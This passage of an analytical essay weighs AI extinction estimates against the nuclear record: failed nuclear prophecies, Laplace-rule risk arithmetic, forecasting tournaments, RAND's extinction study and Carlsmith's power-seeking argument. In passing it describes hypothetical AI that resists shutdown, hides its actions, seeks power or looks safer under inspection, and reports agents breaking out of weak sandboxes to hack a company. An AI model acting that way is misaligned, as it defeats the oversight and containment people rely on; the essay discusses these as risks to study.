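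In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. The error may be much larger in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

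Models are also weaker on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, and as long as people have to supply it, AI research can go no faster than they can decide what to try next.

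## Predictions of nuclear war and eighty years without one

Critics of AI alarm also use a nuclear comparison, to argue for a lower p(doom). Eminent people once predicted nuclear war with great confidence, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The magazine article *Don't Pause AI Research* lists several failed predictions, including one about nuclear war by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and concludes that people should take fears of AI "with a grain of salt".

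Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, traces predictions of catastrophe back to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attack from the air. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor sees fear of AI as the latest in the series, and argues that each time people jumped from claiming that a catastrophe was possible in principle to claiming that it was coming soon.

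### What Snow and Russell predicted

One often-quoted prediction comes from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist. Mueller (2018), a political scientist who thinks people have greatly exaggerated the nuclear danger, writes that in 1960 Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Snow did use the word, but with a condition that Mueller leaves out.

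The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed extracts from the speech in its newsletter. Snow told scientists that the world faced an "either-or". The nuclear powers could accept limits on their weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing, though accepting limits carried some risk. If there was no agreement, the arms race would speed up, and China and several other states would have stocks of bombs within six years. In that case, he said, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of these bombs are going off."

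Neither of these quite happened. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space, but kept testing underground. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the world's stockpile kept growing until the 1980s. Snow's defenders can point to the treaty, but he was certain because he thought that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. States made tens of thousands, and none went off in any of these ways. *Racing Towards Risk* (UNIDIR, 2025) says that nuclear arms races "have not led inexorably to nuclear war".

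Russell gave odds, which makes his forecasts easier to judge. In February 1958 he gave humanity an even chance of still existing in 40 years, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958). In a letter the next year, Russell (1959) denied having said that extinction by the end of the century was the most likely outcome, and wrote that he had said only that "the chances of extinction or survival were even".

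By 1963 Russell was more pessimistic. In Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), the interviewer reminded him that he had warned a rally in October 1961 that they would be lucky to be alive in a year. Russell replied that they had indeed been lucky, and that "the odds are about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, his 1958 forecast implies about a 1.7% chance of extinction each year, and his 1963 forecast about 3.7%.

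Russell's 1963 forecast did badly, but Snow's certainty would have done worse if its condition had clearly held. Russell gave humanity a 25% chance of survival, and humanity survived. Suppose another forecaster in 1963 had given survival a 90% chance. The outcome favours that forecaster over Russell by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. That is a good reason to trust the second forecaster more, although events with a 25% chance happen often.

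Mueller quotes Russell as writing in 1951 that, unless something "quite unforeseeable" happened, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. The century ended with none of these. UnHerd suggests several reasons, including that the Soviet Union collapsed, that the fear of retaliation made war unattractive, and that most countries did not think a nuclear arsenal was worth the trouble.

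### How much risk the record allows

Snow called his reasoning statistical, and in the long run it is sound. If a bomb has the same chance of going off every year, however small, one almost certainly will eventually. But the reasoning does not show when. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of an explosion within ten years is just under 10%. For that ten-year chance to reach 95%, the yearly risk would have to be about 26%.

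Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the yearly risk from the record alone. With 81 years and no use of a nuclear weapon in war, the chance for the next year is

(0 + 1)/(81 + 2) = 1/83 ≈ 1.2%

The result hardly changes if the count starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union's first test ended the American monopoly. Including 1945 as a year in which a country used the bomb doubles the result to 2.4%.

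The same rule can cover a longer period. After *n* years without an event, the chance of another *m* years without one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the 74 years to 2100, this is 82/156, or 53%. Taken by itself, the record therefore implies a 47% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war by then, which people who cite the record as reassurance seldom mention.

If the risk of nuclear use is *r* every year, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − *r*)⁸¹.

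| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use by 2100 at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 31% |
| 1% | 44% | 52% |
| 2% | 19% | 78% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 98% |

A yearly risk of 5% is very hard to reconcile with eighty years without nuclear war. Any yearly risk above about 3.6% would have left less than a 5% chance of avoiding war for that long. A yearly risk of 1% fits the record fairly well. Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour 0.1% by only about two to one.

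Mueller sees only two explanations for the clean record, extraordinary luck or exaggerated risks. The table allows a third, that the risk was serious and avoiding disaster took only ordinary luck. A yearly risk of 1% would be alarming, since it makes nuclear use by 2100 more likely than not, yet the chance of getting through 81 years of it would be close to even. The record is evidence against Snow's certainty and the higher of Russell's estimates, but it does not show that the danger was small.

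The risk of nuclear war surely varied from year to year, and much of it may have come in a few weeks of crisis. This makes little difference to the calculation, because the chance of eighty years without nuclear war depends on the total risk over the period.

### Cuba, Petrov and the question of luck

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there. On 27 October, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close the submarine's captain came to firing the torpedo, and on how much another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, did to calm him down. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the chance of the crisis ending in war at between one in three and even.

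In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles and ground radar had not picked them up. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Twenty years earlier, Russell had told Playboy that the most likely cause of war was a misreading, such as a meteor on a radar screen, after which "someone will press the button".

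The outcome can be attributed to luck or to the safeguards. A less sceptical officer than Petrov might have passed the satellite warning on as real, at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American attack. But Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, several other people would have had to make mistakes before a war began, and the radar existed partly to check reports like this one. Russell took both views of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 he praised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for acting "with great restraint". In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, he said that Khrushchev's "nerve failed" at the last possible moment, and asked, "Can we count on this always happening?"

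Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. When he wrote, there had been sixty-six tails in a row, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of heads. He suggests looking at how the coin fell each time, since an observer learns more from a coin that teeters before falling on tails than from one that drops straight onto it.

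One way to use that information is to split the yearly risk in two:

yearly risk = crises per year × chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war

Suppose a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis comes once every 40 years. If each has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, the low end of Kennedy's range, the yearly risk is about 0.8%. If each has a 1% chance, the yearly risk is 0.025%. Eighty years without nuclear war is too little evidence to choose between these estimates, because even at one in three each, two crises would both end peacefully 44% of the time.

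The record is more informative about lesser scares, because there were more of them. If there were 60 false alarms and confrontations since 1945, and each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through them all would be about 0.2%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 55%. Most incidents on lists of near misses therefore probably did not come very close to nuclear war, though one or two may have.

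The dispute over luck is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the Cold War with worse safeguards. The psychologist Steven Pinker describes the Y2K scare, in which those who took precautions could be compared with those who did not. Computer scientists warned that programs storing the year as two digits would fail worldwide in 2000, and governments and companies spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs. Many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble either, so the repairs cannot be the main reason disaster did not occur.

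Pinker puts the fear of annihilation by AI in the same class as that scare, but he calls nuclear war a real threat that is "nowhere near being solved". Specialists also do not take eighty years without nuclear war as proof of safety. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues (2024), the median estimate among 110 experts was a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045.

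### What survivors can observe

Only survivors can look back on a record of survival, so on this view, eighty years without a nuclear war should not reassure anyone. The same problem weakened the lesson of the atmospheric ignition scare.

Philosophers dispute how far this argument goes. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but it still seems reasonable for him to suspect they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people may take their own survival as some evidence that the danger was low.

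The argument matters much less for nuclear war than for extinction, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. Russell's minimum estimate of the death toll was everyone in Britain and Western Europe, plus half of all Americans and Russians, but even that would have left most of the world's people alive.

The size of the effect depends on how often a war would kill everyone. Take a yearly risk of 1%, which gives a 44% chance of a clean record and a 56% chance of at least one war. If one such history in ten ended in extinction, the chance that people who are still alive would see a clean record is

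0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.9) ≈ 47%

That is only slightly above 44%. With a yearly risk of 5%, the chance rises from 1.6% to 1.7%. The record is therefore still good evidence against a high risk of nuclear war. It provides much less evidence about Russell's other assumption, that a war would end humanity.

### What failed warnings should do to p(doom)

Snow and Russell's mistakes are relevant to AI mainly as evidence about how far to trust eminent people who warn of disaster. Suppose someone who has read the arguments puts p(doom) at 5%, then learns that many leading scientists are worried. If such people warn about 80% of real dangers and 40% of false ones, their warnings have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the estimate rises to 9.5%. If reading about Snow and Russell then persuades the person that eminent people probably warn about 60% of false dangers, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the estimate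 to 6.6%.

If the warnings were worthless, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would go back to 5%. Failed predictions can cancel what other people's warnings added to an estimate, but they give no reason to go below the figure the arguments supported on their own. Cutting p(doom) from 5% to 1% because Russell was wrong about the bomb is the same kind of mistake as doubling it because Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy.

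Even the smaller correction needs care, because critics choose prophecies because they failed. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) reports that American experts were also too complacent, expecting the Soviet Union to take much longer to build an atomic bomb than it did. Palladium grants that some people in the 1930s correctly foresaw the terror bombing of cities, though they overestimated its strategic effect.

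A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. Mueller accepts that "a healthy appreciation of the dangers" led to better practices in nuclear strategy and safety. Snow wanted a test agreement, and three years later there was a partial one. Nobody knows how much such steps reduced the risk, but treating every warning that did not come true as a false alarm assumes that the steps had no effect.

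Landau-Taylor concedes that the failure of vivid predictions may have little bearing on the more careful case for doom, and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He also complains that careful writers avoid stating that their worst fears will come true, so events never prove them wrong. This is a fair complaint about p(doom), because ten safe years would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the chance of extinction in that period were 0.1% as if it were 10%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is closer to Snow's certainty, and reaching a stated deadline safely would all but refute it.

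Some people use the Cold War comparison without drawing conclusions about the size of the risk. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on making AI systems safe, points out that a generation of Americans and Russians lived under a real threat of total nuclear war and "still went about their lives". He says he does not want to debate p(doom) there. He advises people not to dwell on dangers they cannot control, which could be good advice whether p(doom) is 1% or 30%.

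### Deterrence, few actors and weapons that wait

The nuclear record could still lower p(doom) if whatever prevented nuclear war also applies to AI. The usual explanation is deterrence. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes the standard theory, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because each expects to be destroyed if it does. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. The theory assumes that leaders weigh the consequences, but some leaders can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

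Mueller thinks deterrence did little, because Soviet leaders remembered two world wars and never wanted a third. On both explanations, peace lasted because governments did not want war. The same reluctance might also restrain a government considering an AI attack on its rivals. It offers little protection against a developer losing control of a system, since nobody chooses that disaster. Deterrence might not work on the AI system either, because it might have nothing that anyone could threaten to destroy.

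The number of nuclear powers has also stayed small. During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the next election. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons counts nine nuclear-armed countries today. The number matters because each additional actor adds risk. If each of nine actors had an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.9% a year. With 900 actors, it would be 59%.

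The spread of AI resembles the spread of nuclear weapons only in part. For now, few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can make more copies at almost no cost, which is not true of a warhead. Mueller argues that nuclear weapons have spread slowly because they are difficult and expensive to acquire and because possessing them provokes other countries. These obstacles might not apply to a stolen or freely published AI model.

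Nuclear weapons do not act by themselves, which is the difference from AI that matters most for fears of losing control. A missile stays in its silo until people launch it, and in 1983 the Soviet missiles stayed where they were while Petrov made up his mind. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are evidence that people with terrible weapons can refrain from using them, but they are not evidence about a system that pursues its own goals and might resist being switched off.

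One advantage AI has over nuclear weapons is that developers regularly see systems misbehave in minor ways and can correct them, while nobody can practise nuclear war on a small scale and learn from the results. How much this helps depends on whether the minor failures resemble the serious ones and whether the serious ones leave time for correction.

AI also has no comparable record yet. The 81 years without nuclear war count as evidence because usable nuclear weapons existed in all of them. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so the years without an AI catastrophe cannot be counted in Laplace's rule as years of exposure to that risk.

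## AI extinction and nuclear war rated side by side

Some comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons rate the two dangers side by side without drawing on any event in nuclear history. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which names reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### What the 2023 statement compares

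The sentence gives no probability, and nobody can work one out from the rank it gives to AI. Suppose AI has a 0.4% chance of killing all 8 billion people this century, and nuclear weapons have a 4% chance of killing 800 million. The expected numbers of deaths are the same:

- AI: 0.004 × 8 billion = 32 million
- nuclear weapons: 0.04 × 800 million = 32 million

Someone who accepted these figures and counted only deaths would give the two dangers equal priority, even though they thought the nuclear disaster was ten times as likely. A person could therefore sign the statement with a p(doom) well below 1%.

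The statement came with a preamble more than twice its length, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The preamble says the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts take them seriously. Including a probability would have worked against those aims, since people who share the worry disagree widely about the odds. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made a different comparison with nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He cited it as a danger that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce, and asked for the same level of effort on AI.

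News reports simplified the statement. The Decoder's *Existential risk* described it as a call for extreme AI risks "to be taken as seriously as nuclear war". That wording is still about seriousness, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the two disasters are about equally likely.

In *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack call the comparison between AI and nuclear war misleadingly simple. They warn that it encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. They would rather compare AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Most of the harm in a nuclear winter would come from failures that spread from one system to another in ways that are hard to predict. They see AI doing something similar already, through disinformation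 and social media algorithms that deepen political divisions.

Their complaint is about the kind of danger AI poses, and a mistake about that could push a p(doom) either way. Someone who pictures an AI disaster as a sudden attack may overlook slower routes to the same end and give too low a figure, while anyone who thinks a serious AI failure must end in extinction will give one that is too high.

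### How the public took the comparison

Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a sample of Americans; 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a second sample to explain their answers, and published the objections in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. In the second sample, 31.2% disagreed. The most common reason among those who disagreed was that other problems mattered more (36%). Others did not believe that AI would cause extinction (23.4%) or said that it was not a threat yet (21.6%).

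Many of those who disagreed took the sentence to mean that AI is as bad as nuclear war, and rejected it for that reason. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. The comparison seems to have made AI look less dangerous to them, because they already feared nuclear war more. Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but adds that someone can reject the comparison and still be very worried about AI.

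People who denied outright that AI would cause extinction made up about 7% of the second sample (23.4% of 31.2%). The true share of doubters is probably higher, since respondents wrote their reasons in their own words and may not have listed them all. One respondent who thought the threat remote remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

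The survey cannot show whether mentioning nuclear war raised or lowered agreement, because everyone saw the same wording. Agreement is also a poor guide to p(doom), because someone who puts the risk at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 40% could both agree.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Asking people for a probability of each danger is a better way to find out how they compare the two. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised them over four stages. The institute paid for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

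Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Participants also had to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored highest. This rewards people for thinking carefully about what others will conclude from the same evidence, but also for knowing the group, and superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

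The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report them:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
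| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The first column gives the fairer comparison, because essentially the same 88 superforecasters answered all four questions. The second column mixes 13 nuclear specialists with about 30 AI specialists, so part of the difference between its rows may come from differences between the people who enter each field.

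The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The two are compatible if an AI catastrophe is much more likely to kill everyone. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how much more likely:

- nuclear weapons: 0.074 / 4 ≈ 2%
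- AI: 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%

Among the specialists the corresponding figures are about 7% and 25%. (These are ratios of medians, so they need not match what any one forecaster believed.)

The teams' written arguments help to explain the gap. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and no one would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Much of the disagreement about nuclear extinction concerned nuclear winter, which nobody has been able to test. Sceptics about AI also pointed to remote populations, and doubted that an AI would bother to hunt them down. Others suggested that an AI might affect everyone by attacking humans to avoid being switched off, using up resources they need, or changing the environment to suit itself, for example by cooling the planet.

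### What copying would have looked like

If the forecasters had reused their nuclear figures for AI, their estimates of AI extinction would have been lower. The superforecasters' estimate would have been 0.074% instead of 0.38%. The best comparison for the AI specialists is the group of experts who forecast nuclear risk without specializing in it, which should include most of the AI specialists. That group's median for nuclear extinction was 0.19%, about a sixteenth of the AI specialists' 3% for AI extinction.

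The superforecasters also expected the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe to stay roughly constant, while they put the risk from AI near zero until 2030 and higher after that. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) converts their nuclear forecasts into average yearly risks of 0.056% up to 2030, 0.063% up to 2050 and 0.051% up to 2100. The same calculation for AI gives about 0.001%, 0.025% and 0.027%.

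The nuclear precedent is also absent from the main arguments about AI that Hadshar lists. Nuclear weapons appear there as one of the means an AI might use to kill people, along with engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains. The forecasters argued mostly about how soon advanced AI would arrive, whether it would have any reason to harm people, and whether people would hand it control. Some participants wrote down less than others, so a comparison with nuclear weapons could still have influenced them without being recorded.

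The 2023 statement, at least, cannot have influenced the forecasts, because the forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, seven months before it came out. Journalists later put the forecasts in a nuclear context. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, which discusses why superforecasters worry less than AI experts, opens with Fermi's bet before the Trinity test.

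All this counts against the idea that people borrow their AI numbers from nuclear war, but a weaker influence is harder to rule out. Imagine a superforecaster who would have put AI catastrophe at 1.5% and AI extinction at 0.48% if nobody had mentioned nuclear weapons. Thinking about nuclear war first then pulls each answer a quarter of the way towards the matching nuclear figure:

- catastrophe: 1.5% + ¼ × (4% − 1.5%) ≈ 2.1%
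- extinction: 0.48% − ¼ × (0.48% − 0.074%) ≈ 0.38%

Both results match the superforecasters' actual medians. Because the starting figures are invented, the match isn't evidence that the nuclear estimates pulled the AI estimates toward them, but it shows that the medians are consistent with such a pull. The same pull would have raised one AI estimate and lowered the other. It would have made the forecasters too optimistic about extinction, the outcome that p(doom) usually refers to.

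The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Fear of nuclear war may have raised their estimates for AI. But the pattern would also appear if some people have less faith in governments, think civilisation is more fragile, or are more willing to give large numbers. Since the correlation also covers diseases, a general outlook seems a more likely explanation than a specifically nuclear one.

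Four months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. People who reason this way will accept an analogy that suits them without testing it, so an analogy could influence people on either side.

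### What later forecasts have added

The tournament's AI forecasts have proved inaccurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for experts.

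The results do not show that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A forecaster can also underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating what it would do once it had improved.

The speed of progress does affect the estimate, though. In a follow-up question after the tournament, superforecasters whose median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% gave a median of 1% for a world in which AI can fully substitute for human labour by 2070. If nearly all the danger came from such worlds, the two figures imply that they gave such AI only about a 22% chance of arriving by 2070. By the spring of 2026, a newer panel was more confident that advanced AI would arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's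 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform most professionals at non-physical work would arrive before 2100, and expected it by about 2047 if it did.

That works out to roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Combining it with the older 1% gives an extinction risk of at least 0.4%, nearly twice the 2022 figure. The reason for the increase has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. This is only a rough update, because the two surveys asked different people and defined advanced AI differently.

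The institute's panel also looked at how much of the total danger comes from AI. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey of mid-2026 put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, against 10% for one that AI directly causes. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30% if progress is slow. On a rough calculation, everything else, including nuclear war, comes to about 5% in both scenarios:

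- rapid progress: 15% − 10% = 5%
- slow progress: 2% / 0.3 − 2% ≈ 4.7%

The experts' estimate for AI varied fivefold depending on the speed of progress, while their estimate for the other dangers barely changed. This suggests that they don't derive one estimate from the other. Some of them doubted that the dangers can be separated at all, arguing that AI is becoming so widespread that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's mistake could count toward either estimate.

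The nuclear figures are also less reliable than they look. In the 2024 study by Williams and colleagues, which also produced the nuclear experts' median of 5%, 41 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the 2024 figure should be much higher than the earlier one. The tournament's extra five years are too few to explain why it is lower. Changing the respondents or the wording of the question can evidently shift such medians by a factor of two or more. The tournament's twofold gap between nuclear and AI catastrophe therefore deserves little weight, though its fivefold gap for extinction is somewhat more reliable.

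That gap may not hold for everyone. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put AI extinction at 0.088%, close to the whole group's figure for nuclear extinction. But people with high scores gave lower estimates for every danger, so their own nuclear figure was probably lower too.

### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

The forecasters' low figures for nuclear extinction agree with a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humans. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons,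 diseases or climate change to kill everyone, without considering whether it would try.

The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and too spread out for the bombs to hit them all. Fires in the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

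The team found the other two routes more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. But several diseases together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, and the AI would then have to deal with the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

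Vermeer adds that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human support

He thinks developers could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He gives no probability for this, and doubts that extinction forecasts help much in making policy.

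AI differs most from a nuclear arsenal on the last of the four. Once the missiles have landed, a nuclear war has done most of its damage, and the survivors can start to recover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI in control of the world could take as long as it liked to finish wiping out humanity. That weakens RAND's point about survivors, and it fits the tournament, in which superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. But the reply assumes that people have already lost control, so it gives no reason to think that loss is likely.

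RAND's result shows one way nuclear weapons can inflate a p(doom). People often speak of nuclear war as the end of humanity, and someone who does so may count every nuclear war that AI might set off as an extinction. The person in the earlier example had a p(doom) of 10%, including two percentage points for such wars. If only 2% of those wars would kill everyone, as the superforecasters' medians suggest, the two points should shrink to 0.04. With the specialists' figure of 7%, they should shrink to 0.14. Either way, the total falls to just over 8%. This correction applies only if the person means extinction. Someone whose p(doom) covers the permanent collapse of civilisation would need to estimate how often nuclear war leads to that, which RAND's team did not set out to do.

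### LeCun's comparison

Yann LeCun thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but he also calls any estimate of it a wild guess, according to Axios. The tournament's forecasters would share his ranking if a nuclear holocaust means a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters thought such a war about ten times as likely as extinction from AI, and the specialists put the two at 8% and 3%. Both groups thought extinction from AI more likely than a nuclear war that kills everyone.

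LeCun's comparison is also less reassuring than it seems. If someone accepts the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear catastrophe and takes "a lot less likely" to mean ten times less likely, their p(doom) is 0.4%. That is far below what Hinton or Amodei would give, but well above effectively zero. The comparison implies a negligible risk only if nuclear war is itself very unlikely, and most people who study nuclear war do not believe that.

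In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun answered that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". These reasons for being calm have little to do with nuclear weapons, yet LeCun considers nuclear war a much more likely disaster. He may be right about the incidents, but nuclear war is also preventable, since it happens only if people launch the weapons. To support his ranking, he would need to show that developers will contain their systems more reliably than governments have controlled their missiles.

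He also blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. He says many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push". The tournament gives this some support. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the tournament report as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. The movement may have made those experts more worried, or people who were already worried may have joined it. But the movement's influence can hardly explain the whole estimate, since the superforecasters, few of whom had attended a meetup, also thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity.

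## An estimate built from explicit steps

Few people who state a p(doom) publish their reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a nuclear comparison contributed to the number. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is an exception. It breaks the question into six premises and gives each a probability. If the argument depends on a nuclear comparison, that comparison should appear in one of the premises or in Carlsmith's reasons for its probability.

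### Six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. He argues that because power helps with almost any goal, a system whose goals differ from what its designers intended may try to gain and keep power.

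Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
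| Damage: some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith reported this as about 5%, and said he would add a percentage point or two for similar disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Becoming certain of feasibility would have raised the total only to 7.9%, and becoming certain of incentives as well would have raised it to 9.9%. So unless he gave more weight to disasters outside the six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November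 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, and still put the chance that advanced AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits.

### Where nuclear technology comes in

Carlsmith mentions nuclear technology in roughly ten places, usually to contrast it with AI. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, and that a nuclear plant may be dangerous and complicated but doesn't try to look safer than it is during an inspection. An AI system with the wrong goals might do both. He compares such a system to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target rather than to a reactor melting down.

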